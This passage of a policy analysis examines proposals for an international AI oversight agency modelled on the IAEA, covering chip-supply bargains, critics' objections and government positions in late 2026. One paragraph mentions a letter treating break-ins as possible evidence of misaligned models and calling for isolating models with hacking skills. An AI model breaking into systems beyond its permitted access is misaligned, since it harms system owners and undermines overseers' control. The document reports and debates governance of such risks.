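| Large importers, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | A dependable supply of chips | Privacy in their data centres | Yes, unless they can get chips without inspection |
| Countries without large data centres | Cheap access to models, and training for their experts | Very little | Yes, if the benefits are real |
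| China | A way out of export controls | Secrecy, and some independence | No, while it expects to make its own chips |
| United States | A view into foreign data centres | Secrecy at home, and freedom to decide who gets chips | No, at present |

These answers are judgements, and only some rest on Belfield. He expects supplier states to join because they would not want "compute havens", the AI equivalent of tax havens, to undercut their rules. He warns that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions, and thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could prevent allies from undercutting one another, but it would not inspect the data centres in China, which worry Washington most.

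The United States has tried something like this on its own. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip exports to most countries but allowed more to those that met security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it in May and negotiated with individual buyers instead. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Belfield had assumed in 2024 that support for strict export controls would last. If China can buy chips with money alone, an offer of chips will not persuade it to accept inspections.

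### Objections to an agency, and the replies

**Private companies lead the field.** Stewart and other critics point out that governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas companies build the leading AI models. This difference matters less for the legal structure than it seems to, since private firms own many nuclear plants and admit IAEA inspectors because national law requires it. Companies also have some interest in common rules. Belfield expects them to object to supplying a dozen countries with slightly different versions of the same information. Expertise is a harder problem, because early nuclear inspectors could draw on government laboratories that understood reactors at least as well as the operators did, and few governments have anything comparable for frontier AI.

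**Governments do not agree on the danger.** Stewart made this objection in 2023. The critics Belfield answers include Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, who wrote *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that year. Belfield replied that government testing of new models would show how dangerous they are. There is more evidence now than when he wrote, but experts still disagree about what it means. Yann LeCun, who takes the engineering view described earlier, did not sign the October letter, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

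The letter is worded to avoid this disagreement. It allows that the break-ins may be evidence of misaligned models or of careless security, and asks for stronger isolation in either case. Developers testing models with hacking skills would initially keep them off the internet altogether. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can support that measure, but they could hardly agree on MIRI's ban, which makes sense only if superintelligence threatens everyone.

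Treaties are too slow for setting limits on AI computation. More than three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and the founding of the IAEA. If developers halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, a limit written at the start of such a negotiation would be more than ten times too high by the end. Governments could put the duties in the treaty and let a technical board adjust the numbers, but its members would argue over every adjustment.

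Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, criticises the Norway-Finland statement in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says companies could carry on undisturbed during years of negotiation, and that Europe and the United States could enforce their existing AI and hacking laws now. He thinks fines in the billions or prison for executives would soon end the irresponsible behaviour. Governments can enforce these laws while they negotiate. Enforcement would probably help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face sooner than any agency would, though it would not help one government find out what another is building.

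**The IAEA took decades to gain its present powers and still cannot enforce its findings.** Belfield finds this slow growth encouraging, because the agency started with rules for small reactors and gained wider powers as states came to trust it. He would start an AI agency the same way, by having national institutes test models together and compare companies' published promises with their conduct. Inspections would come last. This is politically realistic, but it assumes that governments will have as much time with AI as they had with nuclear power.

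As an enforcement measure, a chip embargo would at least take effect faster than a referral to the Security Council. States could also begin with verification they can do without anyone's permission. Belfield notes that the Soviet Union's objections to inspections held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the superpowers agreed to rely on their own satellites and other intelligence. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

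A more dangerous alternative is for rivals to enforce limits themselves. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) in which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable the data centres involved. To make such threats, states need good information about what their rivals are doing, but carrying out a threat can destroy the source of that information. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, for example, inspectors could no longer track the enriched uranium.

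In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. American resistance to inspection is older than this administration. Belfield recalls that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Even the IAEA has depended on American goodwill, and in 1982 the United States suspended its participation for several months after other members rejected Israel's credentials.

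A group of countries without the US could still set standards, test models sold in their markets and share incident reports, but it could not inspect most of the leading developers or control the supply of chips. The US government has been more willing to accept cooperation that it helps to run, such as its planned incident channel with China. Hassabis's standards body might therefore suit the US better than a UN agency, but other countries might see it as an American institution.

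### Where governments stand in late 2026

The Norway-Finland statement comes closest to a government proposal for an agency. At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories ask companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

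Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text creates no agency, defines no thresholds and binds nobody. The text does not specify who would measure a model's capabilities, which would have to happen before states could meet about a crossed threshold. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative.

Its two sponsors have not settled on a form either. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to A News. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would also prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. The same article reports that Støre sees the G7 and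 G20 as more focused places to start.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Of the five places Belfield considers essential to the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands signed, so the group could not offer chips in return for oversight.

The Trump administration relies on voluntary measures. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA reports that on 11 October the administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The decision restores some outside testing, but the administration and the companies can change the terms.

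China presents itself as a supporter of global governance through the UN. In 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, emphasising development and sharing AI with poorer countries. The World Internet Conference's report, whose leading contributors come from Beijing and Cambridge, also argues for a framework centred on the UN. The report criticises export controls and technological blockades as zero-sum thinking, though it is not a statement of government policy. It would be hard to persuade China to accept a bargain built on those controls, whatever it was offered in return.

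Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, signed the Norway-Finland statement, but on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The two positions are compatible if the law covers companies that sell in Europe and an agency covers everything else. But officials who consider their own law sufficient may not put much effort into a treaty.

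Member states are divided as well. France, Italy and Poland were absent from the first list, although Belfield notes that a French government commission had earlier recommended a World AI Organisation with binding standards. Outside the EU, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts in September about a "technology stability board" to assess models, according to Arab48. Britain will chair the G20 next, and Støre hopes it will take up the Norway-Finland plan there, but the British government has not signed.
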